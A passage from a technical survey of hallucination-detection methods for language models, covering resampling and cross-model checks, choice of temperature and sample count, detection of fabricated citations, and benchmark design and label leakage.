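*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a method for claims that needs less computation. An entailment model sorts 25 new answers to the original prompt by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither, and the detector computes the entropy of the three shares. The five samples in the 1912 example would give 1.05 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10. But if all 25 answers contradict the claim, the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 had entailed it, whereas SelfCheckGPT would give that claim the highest possible score. Anyone who uses entropy for single claims should therefore also check which group is the largest.

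### Rephrasing the question and asking another model

Asking a model the same question in the same words may produce the same mistake each time. In an example from *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT repeatedly answered no to "Is 3691 a prime number?" and offered false divisors such as 7 and 13. It correctly answered yes when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" or whether the number's only factors are one and itself.

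SAC3 has a language model write ten versions of the question and discard any that change the meaning. The generator answers each version once. A second model answers the original question and the ten versions. The detector then compares questions and answers as pairs, because a "no" to one wording can mean the same as a "yes" to another. Each pair that differs in meaning from the original pair counts as 1 and each match as 0. Averaging these values gives Z_Q for the generator's answers to the new wordings, Z_M for the second model's answer to the original question and Z_QM for its answers to the new wordings. The final score is

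Z = Z_Q + λ · (Z_M + Z_QM),

where λ sets how much weight the second model gets. It was 1 in most of the experiments.

The most informative tests used human-labelled answers from GPT-3.5 to 250 HotpotQA questions and 250 NQ-Open questions. The second model was Guanaco 33B, which is open.

| What the detector compares | HotpotQA (AUROC) | NQ-Open (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers to the original question | 0.742 | 0.705 |
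| Answers to rephrased questions | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| The second model's answers | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Both of the last two | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Rephrasing improved detection by about 0.07 on both HotpotQA and NQ-Open. Adding a second model helped considerably on HotpotQA, where that model answered the questions better than GPT-3.5 did, but it didn't help on NQ-Open. Like a closed-book judge, a second model is most useful when it has information that the generator lacks.

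SAC3 also reports scores above 0.99, but these come from artificial yes-or-no questions. In one set, every number in the questions was prime, and the false answers were all "No, it is not a prime number". A detector could get a perfect score on that set by flagging every "no".

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of using a second model. It uses five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measures how much less similar answers from different models are than answers from the same model. Adding this gap to the usual measure of self-consistency improved results across ten long-form tasks, and it helped most when a single model's answers agreed with one another but were wrong.

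### Training a classifier on the comparisons

*HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu et al., 2025) feeds the comparisons to a trained classifier instead of averaging them. For each answer, an entailment model produces six scores. Three are for entailment, contradiction and neither between the answer and the question, and the other three are the average scores between the answer and the other samples. The classifier is either a combination of decision trees or a fine-tuned BERT model, which can also read the question and the answer. The classifier labels every sample, and a majority vote decides whether the generator tends to hallucinate on that question.

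Six open models answered questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and from collections of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions on the website Kaggle. Qwen2.5 32B labelled the training answers by comparing them with the known answers. In a pilot study, its labels matched those of human annotators 89% of the time.

| Method | Jeopardy F1 | Jeopardy AUROC | Kaggle F1 | Kaggle AUROC |
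|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.651 | 0.811 | 0.674 | 0.755 |
| HalluCounter | 0.743 | 0.820 | 0.782 | 0.760 |

The gain of about 0.10 in F1 that Urlana and colleagues emphasise probably comes mostly from a better threshold, since the AUROCs are nearly equal and only F1 depends on the threshold. A user of SelfCheckGPT with some labelled answers could also look for a better threshold.

It is also unclear how much the classifier relies on agreement between answers. On Kaggle answers from a mixture of models, decision trees had an AUROC of 0.72 using only the comparisons between answers and 0.53 using only the comparisons with the question. BERT had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.74 respectively. Giving BERT the text as well raised its AUROC to 0.83, but it may then have learned which topics the generators tend to get wrong.

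The "over 90% average confidence" in the paper's abstract refers to the share of samples that the classifier labelled the same way as the majority, not to accuracy. If the classifier gives every sample the same wrong label, confidence is 100%. For Jeopardy answers from Llama 3 70B, Urlana and colleagues report an average confidence of 100% and an AUROC of 0.60.

### What the extra calls cost

The table shows how much work each method needs to check one short answer (or one claim, for methods meant for longer text), using the settings from the original experiments.

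| Method | Further answers | Comparisons | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with prompting | 20 for the whole passage | 20 per sentence | none |
| Semantic entropy, short answer | 10 | 9 to 45 pairs, in both directions | none |
| Semantic entropy, one claim | 18 | 18 to 36 pairs | 2 prompts to write questions |
| SAC3 | 10 from the generator, 11 from another model | 21 | 1 prompt to rephrase, 10 to check the wordings |
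| HalluCounter | 3 to 10 in total | 9 to 100 | labelled training data |

The number of pairs that semantic entropy compares depends on how much the answers vary. If all ten answers agree, the detector compares nine pairs, but if all ten differ, it compares all 45.

An average GPT-3 passage had eight sentences, so checking one with the prompting version of SelfCheckGPT took 20 more passages and 160 yes-or-no prompts. The entailment version scored only slightly lower, and Manakul and colleagues suggest it as more practical because a small model can do it. SAC3 can generate its answers in parallel, which reduces the waiting time but not the cost. *Decoding Memories* (2025) reduces the computation needed for sampling by reusing the parts that samples have in common.

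### Choosing the temperature

At temperature T, a token with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose the generator's probabilities are 0.6 for 1912 and 0.4 for 1911. At temperature 1, the chance that ten samples all give 1912 is only 0.6%. At 0.5, the probability of 1912 rises to 0.69, and at 0.2 it rises to 0.88. The chance that ten samples all give 1912 at 0.2 is about 29%, and in those cases the detector will measure no disagreement even though the generator's original probabilities were close to even.

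*HACK* (2025) also found this with Mistral models, where more wrong answers looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. *Decoding Memories* uses 0.8 as a compromise, because its samples share more text at lower temperatures.

Sampling at a high temperature can cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues describe a question about US senators that ChatGPT answered correctly at temperature 0 but often got wrong at a higher temperature. A detector that resampled at the higher temperature would have flagged the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy was not very sensitive to the details of sampling, so a temperature of 1 is a reasonable starting point, but the best value can differ between tasks. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on semantic and token-probability features. Their average AUROC on ambiguous questions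 fell from 0.700 at temperature 0.5 to 0.461 at 1.2, while on HotpotQA it rose from 0.634 to 0.706. These classifiers do not work from text alone, and each dataset had only about 200 questions.

### Choosing the number of samples

If the generator gives a different answer one time in five, five samples will miss the disagreement 33% of the time, ten will miss it 11% of the time, and twenty only 1%. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes five or ten samples as typical.

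In tests, taking more samples often helps only slightly. When ChatGPT compared the answers, SelfCheckGPT's correlation with human ratings rose from 76.5 with four samples to 78.3 with twenty. HalluCounter did as well with three samples as with ten. But *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that two detectors improved on NQ-Open up to about 11 samples. SAC3 gained little from more than five rephrased questions, and its developers consider two to four enough for ordinary use.

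Entropy values also depend on the number of samples, so a threshold chosen with five samples will not suit thirty. The entropy of five samples cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) measured the entropy of programs GPT-4o wrote for 175 coding problems, and the average was 1.22 with five samples and 2.23 with thirty.

### Choosing the comparison model

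The comparison model has to detect when two answers differ in fact, however much or little their wording differs. Manakul and colleagues found that weaker language models could not reliably judge whether a sample supported a sentence. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for single-sentence answers because its decisions agreed well with people's. For the biographies, they used a small entailment model. It missed some matches, so they relaxed the rule and grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

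Some detectors group answers as equivalent if their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, are similar enough. This is convenient in languages with few good entailment models. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses multilingual embeddings with a similarity threshold of 0.75, which native speakers helped to choose. However, sentences with different dates can have very similar embeddings, so this method may group conflicting answers together.

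This may have affected the newest results for semantic entropy. Pawar and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.4 with seven datasets of 30 to 200 items, and the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62. They grouped answers by embedding, with thresholds between 0.80 and 0.95. In one of their examples, the wrong answer differs from the right one only in the year, 2021 instead of 2022. A detector that groups those two answers together will wrongly count them as agreeing.

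Pawar and colleagues also computed a version of entropy that uses how similar each pair of answers is, instead of sorting the answers into groups. With the same GPT-5.4 answers, the AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.75 on summaries of financial texts and from 0.50 to 0.77 on reading handwritten cheques. The answers evidently differed in ways that the grouping had hidden. But for GPT-4.1 mini's financial summaries, the AUROC fell from 0.50 to 0.47. Both tasks give the model a text or an image to work from, so these results are only indirect evidence about questions answered from memory.

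### When correct answers differ

Some questions have several right answers. For example, Pawar and colleagues' tests include a question about the size of a criminal jury. Juries are larger in some jurisdictions than in others, so 6, 7, 12 and 15 all count as correct. A generator that gives different accepted answers in different samples is not making a mistake.

The same thing happens when a user asks a model to name a woman who has won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. If four of ten samples name Marie Curie, three name Irène Joliot-Curie and three name Dorothy Hodgkin, all ten are correct, but the entropy is 1.09 nats, higher than the 0.90 nats for the samples that disagreed about the year of Curie's prize. Any entropy threshold low enough to flag the wrong date would also flag these correct names.

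A detector that looks for contradictions should work better, because "Dorothy Hodgkin won the prize" does not contradict "Irène Joliot-Curie won the prize". Checking whether one answer *supports* the other would not help, because neither does. Where possible, the simplest remedy is to make the question more specific before resampling, for example by stating which country's juries it is about.

Answers can also differ in how much detail they give. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so mutual entailment put them in separate groups and the detector wrongly reported a confabulation. The relaxed rule they used for biographies would have grouped the answers together. Asking only for the year would have done the same,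 and it also makes answers shorter and easier to compare.

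## Checking citations from the reference string alone

A citation has a more regular form than ordinary prose. It usually gives the authors, title, journal or conference, and year, and sometimes a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to the work. A detector can assess each part separately, so it might recognise an invented reference without knowing the subject, depending on what is wrong with the reference.

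### Three ways a citation can fail

The cited work may not exist, as with the Halloran and Wirth article in the Curie answer. The citation may mix real and invented details, such as a real title with the wrong authors. Or the work may exist exactly as cited but not support the claim. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) treats these as three levels of increasing difficulty.

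A detector cannot tell from the reference string alone whether a work supports the claim. If the Curie answer had cited a real biography as its source for 1912, with accurate reference details, the reference would look the same whether the biography gave 1912 or 1911. A detector that also uses the claim might flag a title on an unrelated subject, but it would need the biography to check the date.

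References that mix correct and incorrect details are nearly as hard to detect. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, built test citations by changing one detail of a real reference at a time, such as shifting the year by one to five years, swapping the conference for another plausible one, or substituting a well-formed DOI from a different paper. A reference changed this way still looks normal, though occasionally two of its details conflict. For example, an arXiv preprint's identifier starts with the year and month of posting, so an identifier from October 2022 does not fit a preprint dated 2019.

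A wholly invented reference gives a detector more evidence, because the model has made up every part and may do so in a recognisable way. But a correct format is not evidence that the work exists. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models for references and sometimes added a strict range of publication years. When given the range, Claude Sonnet went outside it in only 1.5% of its citations, but the share of its citations that the researchers could match to a real work fell from 38% to 12%.

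### Naser's audit and classifier

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) is the main test of what can be learned from the reference string alone. Naser asked ten models to list papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Some prompts asked for the most influential papers and others for recent advances, and each model answered each prompt three times. The models worked from memory and were told to cite only papers they were confident existed. Naser collected 69,557 citations.

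A program then looked for each citation in three databases (Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scored the closest match from 0 to 100:

score = 0.6 · title similarity + 0.2 · author overlap + 0.2 · year agreement.

In the main analysis, Naser counts a citation as real if it scores at least 80 and as fabricated otherwise. By this rule, 41.7% of the citations were fabricated, with rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

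The databases supplied only the labels. The classifier uses 27 features of the string, including the title's word count, the number of authors, the length of the journal's name, whether there is a DOI, and the paper's age. The best version uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.726 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features.

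The best single feature was the paper's age, which scored 0.619. Citations labelled real were older on average than the others (11.7 years against 10.5), listed slightly more authors (2.07 against 1.81), and contained "et al." more often (22% against 5%). The boosted trees did much better than any single feature because they could combine features.

The Halloran and Wirth citation has no "et al.", which counts slightly against it, but its 1987 date probably counts in its favour because it is much older than the average citation in either group.

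Naser also trained the classifier on nine models at a time and tested it on the tenth. The average AUROC was 0.834, with large differences between models.

| Model left out of training | Labelled fabricated | Median number of times others have cited its real papers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 743 | 0.916 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 743 | 0.893 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 1,036 | 0.888 |
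| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 731 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 675 | 0.882 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 668 | 0.866 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 630 | 0.836 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 1,133 | 0.761 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 362 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 359 | 0.672 |

### What the classifier may have learned instead

These scores show how well the classifier predicts Naser's labels, and many of the labels are probably wrong. As a check, GPT-4.1 mini searched the web for 225 of the citations, 75 from each of three score bands. It judged as real all 75 that scored 80 or more, 71 of the 75 that scored from 65 to 79, and 8 of the 75 that scored lower.

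Naser discusses the last figure, which suggests that about one in ten of the lowest-scoring citations was real. The middle band matters more because its citations make up 58.3% of those the main analysis counts as fabricated. If the samples are representative, about 60% of the "fabricated" citations refer to real works, and the share of invented works is closer to 17% than 42%. Many of the citations to real works presumably had a wrong detail that lowered their score. The classifier may therefore be separating accurate citations from slightly inaccurate ones as much as real works from invented ones.

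GPT-4.1 mini may also have been too lenient. Zhao and colleagues used a similar matching score and had people check 35 citations from its middle band. They found that 16 were invented and only 4 were real, and could not settle the other 15. The study's measure of title similarity is looser, so invented titles could reach the middle band more easily. Still, the difference is large enough that people should check a sample of Naser's middle band too.

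Another problem is that the matching score and the classifier's strongest features both depend on authors and year. Suppose a model cites a real paper with exactly the right title, but gives the conference year when the database lists the preprint year, and gets half the authors wrong. The score is 60 + 10 + 0 = 70, so the citation is labeled "fabricated". Recent papers may be more likely to have two dates like this, so a classifier could improve its score by flagging recent years without learning to detect invented citations. Similarly, if the program fails to extract the authors from a citation, the matching score drops and the author string looks short. This is an inference from how the labels work, and Naser did not test it.

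The year does seem to help predict whether a citation is real. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models generate computer science citations and labelled them by title alone. The share it could not verify rose from 28% for citations dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Training data covers recent work less well, so this pattern would shift with a model's training cutoff. A detector that relied on the year would also be more likely to flag genuine 2025 papers.

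The classifier could also have memorised well-known papers. Models often cite the same ones, and the year and the exact lengths of the title, author list and journal name are nearly enough to identify a paper. Naser describes test folds balanced by label but not grouped by paper, so copies of one citation could appear in both training and test data. Training on nine models' citations and testing on the tenth's does not prevent this, because the models may cite the same papers. The classifier's two lowest AUROCs fit this explanation, since they were for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which cited the least-known papers. The third lowest does not fit, since it was for GPT-5-nano, which cited the best-known papers.

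Some of the citations may have come from the prompt instead of the model's memory. Naser's 15,150 responses include some for which the prompt listed candidate papers and the model had to choose five. The fabrication rate was 74.1% for requests for recent papers and 55.0% for influential ones, but only 41.7% overall. Either the data contain many citations copied from the lists, or Naser calculated the first two rates on a different subset. If many citations were copied, the classifier may have partly learned how the lists were formatted. Naser doesn't report the classifier's results without the copied citations.

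### The missing frontier models

Naser left out the largest models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, and specialised reasoning models. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models. The models had no web search and had to supply a missing reference for each of 69 biomedical passages. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its responses, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 77.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time.

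The author list was the least accurate part of the citations. When the 26 models cited a real paper with a working identifier, they got the journal right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. When the list was wrong, usually the first author was correct and the coauthors were invented.

Naser's classifier learned that fabricated citations tend to have short author lists, so it could miss a citation that gives a real paper several invented coauthors, because that list may be of normal length. The features that worked on small models in early 2026 may work less well on models that more often cite real papers with the wrong authors. Nobody seems to have tested this.

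### Keeping only the citations that recur

Naser also tested two filters that ignore the form of the string. One uses resampling, asking a model the same question three times and keeping only the citations that recur. By Naser's labels, 28.6% of citations that appeared in only one response were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two.

The other filter keeps citations that several models give in response to the same prompt. Only 16.5% of the titles given by a single model were real, but 87.4% of those given by two models were. For three models, Naser gives 95.6% in the abstract and 91.8% in section 6.1. The abstract's figure seems to cover three or more models, and the one in section 6.1 exactly three. Section 6.1 also gives 92.1% for four models and 97% for five or more, so these three groups together could well average 95.6%.

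These percentages measure how many of the kept citations are real, but not how many real ones the filters discard. The filters probably discard real citations to obscure works most often, because fewer models have memorized them. The supplied lists could also make both filters look better than they would be in ordinary use, because models choosing from the same list of real papers would agree often, even if they had never seen the papers in training.

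Xu and colleagues provide a separate check. They repeated the same prompts and measured how often titles recurred:

stability = 1 − (distinct titles / total citations).

Ten citations with six distinct titles would have a stability of 0.4. For GPT-5, stability was 0.51 for real citations and 0.04 for invented ones, so recurrence separates the two groups well. For DeepSeek, whose invented titles recurred fairly often, the figures were 0.58 and 0.23. All 13 models repeated real titles more than invented ones. The labels here depended only on the title, which avoids the problem with authors and years.

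A false reference can also recur because models have learned it. Xu and colleagues found the same faulty citation of a paper called AugMix in 16 conference papers. A model trained on those papers could repeat the mistake every time, and so could other models.

### The fabricated citations at NeurIPS 2025

Some fabricated references have reached published papers. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It identified 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of them, and its staff checked each citation. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts these citations by their most obvious fault.

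| Main fault | Citations |
|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 |
| A working identifier that leads to a different paper | 4 |
| Placeholder text left in | 2 |
| A plausible but non-existent title, possibly credited to a real researcher | 1 |

Only one person did the sorting, and the categories overlap. The set also contains no citations to real works that don't support the claim, because GPTZero's tool did not check for them.

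A few of these references would be easy to catch from the string alone, such as one that gives the author as "Firstname Lastname" and another that credits "John Smith and Jane Doe". Most look ordinary. For example, one cites MuSR, a real paper on testing language models' reasoning, but gives the wrong conference and year, leaves out two authors and adds someone who isn't an author. A detector would need information about the paper to catch these errors.

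Each paper had three to five expert reviewers, and Ansari concludes that reviewers do not routinely check citations. That is probably true, since even the placeholder text was left in. But GPTZero searched only accepted papers, so its set leaves out fabricated citations that reviewers caught and authors removed, and can't be used to estimate the share that reviewers miss. Some authors may also have added references after the review.

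Naser classified only 6% of fabricated citations as complete inventions, compared with Ansari's 66%. This is partly because GPTZero tried to exclude real works, while more than half of Naser's fabricated citations are probably real works with a mistake. The definitions also differ. Naser's categories depend on how closely a citation resembles some database record, and an invented title made of common phrases will somewhat resemble a real one.

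*Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this resemblance for the same 100 NeurIPS citations by comparing each with its closest match in Semantic Scholar. Title similarity averaged 62 out of 100, even though every citation was fabricated. Author similarity was a much clearer signal. The tool rated 66 citations "likely hallucinated" and could extract authors from 47 of them, for which author similarity averaged only 3.5.

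### Asking the model who wrote it

Comparing authors normally requires a database, but a language model may be able to name a paper's authors without one. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used this to check references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*. They had GPT-4, ChatGPT, GPT-3 and three Llama 2 models each produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics. A title counted as real if a web search for the exact wording returned a result. Four experts checked 100 titles and agreed with these labels on at least 99.

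The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. In the *direct* method, they asked whether the work existed, sampled ten replies and used the share of yes answers as the score. In the *indirect* method, they asked three times, in separate conversations, who wrote the work. The model then estimated the overlap between each pair of author lists, and the score was the average. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one reply listed four authors and another listed three different ones, so their overlap was 0.

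If a cited work is invented, a model asked repeatedly who wrote it should give different names, because a guessing model has many possible answers to choose from. Asking whether the article exists is less useful, since a guessing model can easily say yes ten times in a row.

The indirect method worked best for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. The two methods performed similarly for GPT-4, with AUROCs of 0.878 for the indirect method and 0.887 for the best direct question. Combining them worked better than using either alone. Neither method was effective for the smaller Llama 2 models.

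In a sample of GPT-4's titles, 26 of 30 invented works had an overlap of 0, compared with 2 of 30 real ones. The exceptions are often easy to explain. For example, GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and credited it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called "Introduction to Operations Research". Real works can also fail the check if the model can reproduce the title but not the authors.

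Topaz and colleagues' results suggest that this second kind of failure may still be common, since many models invent coauthors for real papers. Comparing only first authors might help, because models usually get those right. When a citation already includes authors, a detector could also compare them with the model's answers. Agrawal and colleagues worked only from titles and tested neither variation.

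Xu and colleagues had much less success with a direct question. They gave 13 models 100 complete references from published papers, half of them invalid, and asked whether all the details were accurate. Average accuracy was 38%, even with web search turned on, while guessing would give about 50%. Only one model did better than guessing, and it did so by rejecting nearly everything. Ignorance alone doesn't easily explain accuracy below 50%, so some replies may have been unusable and counted as wrong. The references had also passed peer review and could be wrong in a single detail, so they were probably harder to judge than the titles in the 2023 study.

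### Which checks need no lookup

Ali and Elawady propose a three-stage procedure that examiners of student dissertations can follow by hand or with a chatbot. "Zero-cost" in the title means the procedure needs no paid detection tool. Every stage as written requires a lookup, but parts of the first two have substitutes that don't.

| Stage | What the procedure requires | What a detector could do without a lookup |
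|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | Follow the DOI or link, or search for the title | Look for placeholder text, malformed DOIs and future dates; ask a model for the authors |
| Are the details right? | Compare the authors, year, venue and pages with a database record | Look for details that conflict with each other |
| Does the work support the claim? | Read the cited passage or the abstract | Nothing useful from the string alone |

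Ali and Elawady tried the first two stages on 100 citations, 10 of them invented and 10 with corrupted details. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all 10 invented citations, and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 9, missing one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. At best, each model caught only some of the corrupted details. Ali and Elawady do not report how many of the 80 unaltered citations the models flagged by mistake, so the precision is unknown.

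Naser suggests a different order, starting with the string classifier, then checking whether models agree, and searching a database only for citations still in doubt. The first two steps need no lookup, and Naser estimates that the classifier would avoid 40% to 60% of the searches. However, citations that the classifier flags are treated as likely fabrications without further checks. In a list where nearly all the references are real, most of those flags would be false alarms, so real works would be rejected without a search. The time saved is also small for a single document. Naser's database searches took a median of 1.2 seconds per citation, so checking 40 references would take about a minute. Anyone with database access should search for every reference.

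## Testing a detector and setting its threshold

A detector's published scores depend heavily on which model wrote the test answers, how the researchers labelled them and how many were false. Anyone who plans to rely on a detector should therefore test it on the kind of answers it will check.

### A test procedure

1. Put realistic questions to the generator in use, with its normal prompt and settings, and save the answers it gives freely.
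2. Have people label each answer correct, wrong or a refusal. They should be able to look things up but should not see the detector's scores.
3. Split the answers by topic, so that no topic appears in both the training data and the test data. If the detector will also check other generators, leave at least one of them out of training. Keep a separate set of answers for choosing the threshold.
4. Run some trivial baselines on the same test answers.
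5. Report the AUROC with a confidence interval, and the recall and false-positive rate at the chosen threshold, for each kind of question.

Labelling outputs by hand is slow. A language model that sees reference answers can label most of them, provided that people also label a random sample and their labels mostly match the model's. Labels based on word overlap are unsuitable because they bias the test towards detectors that count words.

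The split by topic prevents a classifier from scoring well just by learning which topics the generator gets wrong. Testing on a generator left out of training shows whether the detector depends on patterns specific to one model's text. Naser's citation classifier, for example, did much better on some unseen models than on others.

A good baseline can exploit a shortcut but has little ability to judge whether an answer is true. One such baseline counts words. Another is a classifier that uses only the question and can learn which questions are hard. A simple classifier that uses only the answer's words can show whether the false answers have a recognisable style. For a resampling detector, the obvious baseline is word overlap between the samples.

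The test set also needs enough errors. If 1% of answers are false, a random sample of 1,000 will have about ten errors. A detector that catches eight of them has a measured recall of 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. Adding harder questions produces more errors, though perhaps of a different kind. The base rate still has to be estimated from a random sample of ordinary answers.

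### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Many test sets are *constructed benchmarks*, in which someone wrote the false answers or prompted a model to write them. This can cause *label leakage*, where a detector can use something in the data to predict the label without judging whether the answer is true. In a *live-generated benchmark*, models answer freely and their answers are labeled afterwards.

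*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets, using Llama 3.3 70B as the main model. Most of the detectors read internal states. Four of the datasets put a correct answer and a false one in the same prompt, and the other two were live-generated.

To measure the leak, they used a control that compares only words:

similarity = cos(TF-IDF of the false answer, TF-IDF of the reference answer).

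The cosine is 1 if two answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. The control's AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer with popular misconceptions.

This control needs the reference answer, so nobody could use it as a detector. Its score suggests how well a method could do by comparing words when the prompt contains the correct answer, as these prompts did. Two methods that read internal states scored a perfect 1.00 on HaluEval with these prompts.

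The 0.98 is less conclusive than it looks. The published formula gives one number for each pair of answers, but the paper does not explain how it ranks the true answer against the false one. If the true answer was compared with itself, the perfect match would almost guarantee a high score.

DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's classifier that uses a model's internal states, scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers but 0.62 in a rerun where the model answered freely. Some of the drop may be because a model's own mistakes differ from those ChatGPT wrote on request. Still, a builder who had seen only the first score would have badly overestimated how well the detector works on freely written answers.

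Live generation does not remove every shortcut. The paper's overview reports a word-control score of about 0.50 on the live-generated sets, but the detailed results give 0.77 on one of them, HaluBench, and no score on the other, RAGTruth. There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact values. For example, DRIFT's score on the medical questions is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

This leak does not affect a single-text detector, because its prompt never contains both answers. The detector can still learn the style of the false answers, as happened with the claims in FEVER, so a baseline given only the answer is a better control for it than one that uses the reference.

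Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on the others, which exposed failures that a test on held-out answers from the same dataset would have missed. After training on HaluBench, it scored 0.80 on new HaluBench answers but 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. After training on RAGTruth, it scored 0.31 on HaluBench, which means it tended to rank correct answers as more suspicious than false ones.

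### How scores vary with the task

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, uses models' free-form answers on 17 datasets. The main tests used four small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer by comparing it with the references, and the researchers left out refusals.

Three of the 16 detectors use only text. One prompts the generator to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 1. The other two, SelfCheckGPT and lexical similarity, draw five more samples and compare them. SelfCheckGPT uses either BERTScore or an entailment model for the comparison, and lexical similarity uses word overlap. The table gives the average AUROC for each of the four text-only methods, counting the two versions of SelfCheckGPT separately.

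| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (eight datasets) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Summaries | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Science problems | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Code | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Choosing software tools | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
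| Other languages | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| All datasets | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Summaries are at or near the bottom for every model. Two good summaries of one article can pick out different facts, which may explain why disagreement between samples is a weak sign of error in summaries.

AUROCs for code are also low, and some may be no better than guessing. Li and colleagues chose the direction of each detector's score on the test set, which would explain why none of their published AUROCs is below 0.5. Reversing a detector with an AUROC of 0.45, for example, gives 0.55. This matters most on small test sets, and HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, had only 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B. On a set that small, a detector that scored answers at random would average about 0.59 if the researchers always picked the better direction. The 95% confidence interval for BERTScore is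 also wide on HumanEval, from 0.47 to 0.87, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 on the 1,964 TriviaQA answers.

The averages in the table understate how well detectors work on short factual questions. On TriviaQA, comparing samples with the entailment model gave AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.92 for the four models. The same method scored only 0.66 or 0.67 on TruthfulQA, where a model may well repeat a misconception in every sample. The question-answering average also includes multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage, on which text-only detectors often did worse.

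Stated confidence was the weakest of the four methods on Llama 3.2 3B, with an average of 0.580. The entailment model averaged 0.679, plain word overlap 0.692 and BERTScore 0.693, so for this generator BERTScore's neural comparison was almost no better than word overlap.

Li and colleagues conclude that comparing samples is usually more reliable than asking a model how confident it is. That was true of both small Llama models, but for the Qwen models all four methods were within about three points of each other. With Llama 3.3 70B, which they tested on seven datasets, stated confidence did better, averaging 0.71 compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for the three sampling methods. Perhaps larger models are better at judging their own answers. A ranking of detectors on a 3-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about which will work best on a much larger one.

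### Other languages

Three of the four models scored lower in the "other languages" row than on question answering, but the format of the questions may matter more here than the language. The row comes from Belebele, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages, and the four text-only methods also did poorly on two sets of English multiple-choice questions, with averages between 0.55 and 0.67. Compared with those English sets, Belebele scores were about five points higher for two models and one to three points lower for the other two.

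*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (January 2026) compares languages more directly by translating the same factual questions. Four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The next table shows their average accuracy on 2,500 questions about capitals. The last column shows the size of the change in AUROC for a text-only version of SelfCheckGPT based on word frequencies. These changes are calculated from the study's reported ratios, which don't show whether AUROC rose or fell.

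| Language | Correct answers | Difference from English | Change in AUROC |
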